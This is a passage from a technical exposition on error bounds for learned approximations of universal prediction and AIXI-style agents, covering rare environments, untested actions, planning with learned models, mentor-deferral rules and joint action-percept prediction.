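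The predictor does better on rare environments if they belong to a larger family. Suppose 10,000 environments, each with a weight of one in a million, together make up 1% of the training data. If the predictor is used only on this family, C is 100 and the bound is about 9 on average over the family. The predictor can still do far worse on one member than on the others.

The theorems take η as given. With finite data, the expected KL divergence can be infinite, because the network may assign probability zero to something that never occurred in training. Li and Teng avoid this problem by measuring the approximation in squared error, and prove that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For 20 fair coin flips, the proof gives no guarantee without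 trillions of training sequences.

### Rare environments and rare actions

Unlike a forecaster, an agent influences which situations it meets, and the actions in its training data may differ from those it later chooses. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case. One policy collects the training data, from which a network learns to predict the percept that follows each history and action, to within η bits of the mixture. A different policy then acts.

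The error at a given prediction matters more if the new policy meets that situation more often than the training policy did. When μ is the true environment, the ratio between the two frequencies is

(frequency of h and a under the new policy / frequency under the training policy) × w(μ | h) / w(μ)

Here h is the history, a is the action, and the mixture determines both frequencies in the first factor. That factor measures how rare the actions were in training. The second factor measures how much the evidence so far has raised the weight of the true environment. It starts at 1 and can rise to 1/w(μ), when the evidence has ruled out every other environment.

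In the game of Left and Right, suppose B has weight 0.01 and the training policy looks on the first step in 1% of games. The new policy always looks on the first step, and the two policies play the same way after that. If B is true, the ratios are as follows.

| What the agent predicts | Share of training games with this situation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What Look will show | 1% | 100 |
| Rewards after Look has shown "B" | 0.01% | 10,000 |

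When the agent predicts what Look will show, it has no evidence about the environment yet, so only the action's rarity matters. After the look, both kinds of rarity matter and their effects multiply. Suwandi gives a three-step example with the same structure. The rare action can come before the revealing observation because a later prediction comes after both.

If Γ is the largest ratio, the total squared error is at most

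0.69 · (√(log(1/w)) + √(Γ · η))²

With a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and an action that occurs in 1% of training games, Γ is 100 if nothing identifies the environment before the last prediction, and an η of 0.01 makes Γ · η equal to 1. If something identifies the environment early, Γ can reach about 105 million and Γ · η about a million. Suwandi proves that the full product is unavoidable for infinitely many environments in the universal mixture, up to a constant factor. It remains unavoidable even if the predictor must be computable, though Suwandi's construction uses a different predictor for each environment and sets no limit on running time.

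### Planning with a learned model

Prediction errors matter to an agent only if they change what it does. One of Suwandi's examples resembles the earlier case of an agent with wrong models of a lever it never pulled. A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and an exploratory action gives the same reward with probability 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1 for the exploratory action. The training policy always chose the safe action, so the data include no outcomes of the exploratory action and η is zero. An agent that plans with the model chooses the safe action, and its expected reward is 0.4 lower than if it had explored.

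If the model instead overestimates the reward from a sequence of actions, the planner is more likely to choose that sequence. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps and receives a reward of 1 at the end with probability 0.5, unless it always chose the first action. If it did, the true probability is 0.25, but the model puts it at 0.75. A training policy that acts at random produces this sequence about once in a million games, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to η. The planner compares all the sequences and picks this one, so its expected reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

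Suwandi's general bound separates situations that the training data cover well from those they cover badly. Let total reward lie between 0 and 1, and choose a number c of at least 1. Let δ be the probability that a policy ever enters a situation that is more than c times as frequent under that policy as it was in training. Then the policy's value according to the model differs from its value in the mixture by at most

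δ + √(0.35 · c · η)

For example, if η is 0.001 and the policy has a 5% chance of entering situations that are more than ten times as frequent under it as in training, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. The planner's loss compared with the mixture policy is at most the sum of two such errors, one for each policy, plus any error in the planning itself. In the example with the safe action, the better policy always enters a situation that never occurred in training, so its δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

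Neither term can be dropped. If a policy takes an untested action with probability q, and the model is completely wrong about that action's reward, the estimated value is off by q even when η is zero. The square root matters when two actions are nearly equal. Suppose a risky action is 0.1 worse than a safe one, the model predicts that it is 0.1 better, and the training policy took it a tenth of the time. Then η is about 0.012, and the planner chooses the risky action and loses 0.1. If both differences are 0.01 instead, η is about a hundredth as large, but the loss is still a tenth as large. When every suboptimal policy is worse by some minimum amount, a small enough η eliminates the loss.

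These results compare the planner with the mixture policy only on average over the environments. If Left and Right have equal value in the mixture, an arbitrarily small error can make the planner switch from one to the other. Its average value doesn't change, but in one of the two environments it loses all the reward it would have earned.

The same errors affect agents that rely on a mentor. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* hands control to its mentor when its expected value falls to −1, and its rewards can be as low as −L. Suwandi shows that for a finite version of this rule, the error in the expected value can grow in proportion to L + 1. If L is two million, this bound guarantees an error below 1 only when η is less than a trillionth of a bit, even if the training data covers every situation perfectly. The error may also be concentrated in rare histories. If a history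 occurs in one training game in a thousand, the remaining divergence after it can be up to 1,000 times η.

Even if the learned agent yields at the same moments as the ideal one, it may act differently at other times. When Left and Right have equal value, neither agent has a reason to yield, but the learned agent may choose the side that fails.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Suwandi's model predicts only percepts and takes the agent's actions as given, as AIXI's mixture does. A network trained on complete records of behaviour also learns to predict the actions. Suppose the training records come from players of Left and Right who already knew the environment. Half the players were in A and always played Left, and half were in B and always played Right. In these records, every choice earned a reward.

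A predictor with the lowest possible log loss on these records predicts a full reward for both Left and Right, because it treats each action as evidence about the environment. An agent that plans with this predictor has no reason to look. It picks a side with a predicted reward of 10 but gets 5 on average, while the mixture policy gets 9. The predictor has an η of zero with respect to the records, but it has learned a mixture over players and environments together. Suwandi excludes this case by requiring that the same policy collect the data in every environment, without access to the environment's identity.

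Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the universal version of this problem. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal mixture for sequences to the whole history of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis predicts actions as well as percepts, so an action increases the weight of the hypotheses that gave it high probability. If the policy and the environment were independent under the prior, these changes would cancel out and leave AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor. The universal prior over joint histories doesn't assume this independence.

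One simple environment repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, back to it. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some weight w, so the probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below w, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor's probability for the correct percepts falls to zero. The joint predictor can therefore fail to learn a rule that a person would notice within a few steps.

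The failure partly depends on the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales the probabilities at every step to add up to one, the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is not known whether this also works for random environments.

The harmful action sequences are ones an adversary would choose, and no program can produce them. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, so they have not shown that it behaves badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that the agent's behaviour, like AIXI's, is probably too hard to compute to belong to its own class, so this may again be the non-realizable case.

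### Choosing a specialised model for rare environments

None of these theorems describes a particular trained model. Applying them to a language model requires knowing η, but the training loss gives only the sum of η and the entropy of the data, and nobody knows the entropy of human text. There is also no agreed list of the sources behind such text, or agreed weights for them. No single computable predictor can stay within a fixed η of the universal mixture at every sequence length. Suwandi proves this with a sequence that always continues with a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 5/8.

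The lower bounds show that a predictor with a small η can fail badly, but they don't show that training would produce one that does. The predictor in Li and Teng's construction makes a strangely specific mistake. A real network might do well in a rare environment because that environment resembles common ones.

But a network could also fail in a more ordinary way. Suppose it never learns an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ and treats that environment's perfectly predictable bits as coin flips. Over sequences of 256 bits, this raises the average training loss by only 0.00024 bits per sequence. In a training run of 64 million sequences, about 61 would come from this environment. Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why language models do well on benchmarks and poorly on some rare tasks. This is plausible, but their paper contains no experiment that tests it.

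These results strengthen the case for specialised models. Compared with an exact mixture, a perfect specialised model for an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ saves at most 20 bits over the whole sequence. Compared with a learned mixture with an η of 0.01, it might save thousands. When the environment is uncertain, a forecaster can mix the predictions of the learned predictor and the specialised model, giving each an initial weight of one half and updating the weights by Bayes' rule. By the log(1/w) bound, it then loses at most one bit more than the better of the two.

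A designer can also train a single network on more examples of the rare environment. If that environment makes up 10% of the training data, and training still reaches an η of 0.01, Li and Teng's bound on the extra squared error there falls from 7,900 to about 3. For the original mix of environments, the average bound rises from 0.007 to 0.17. If the designer can sort the training data into categories, they could minimise the largest excess loss in any category, a worst-case criterion like those in the previous section. The bound for each category then doesn't depend on how rare the category is, and the network doesn't need the category as an input when it is in use.

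These remedies all require knowing which rare environments matter. For cases where this is unknown, Li and Teng suggest minimising the average square of each sequence's loss instead of the average loss, which gives more influence to sequences that the network predicts very badly. The η/w term in the bound then becomes √(η/w), and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length. However, η is now in squared bits and may be harder to make small.

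For an agent that acts, more data from the rare environment help only if they include the actions the agent will consider. Suwandi shows that if a share γ of the training episodes follows the policy the agent will later use, the first factor in the ratio is at most 1/γ, or 20 for a share of 5%. Adding environments while collecting data with the same cautious policy doesn't lower this factor. In the example where the planner lost 0.4, the class contained only one environment, so the model was already specialised, but it was still wrong about the exploratory action because nobody had tried it.
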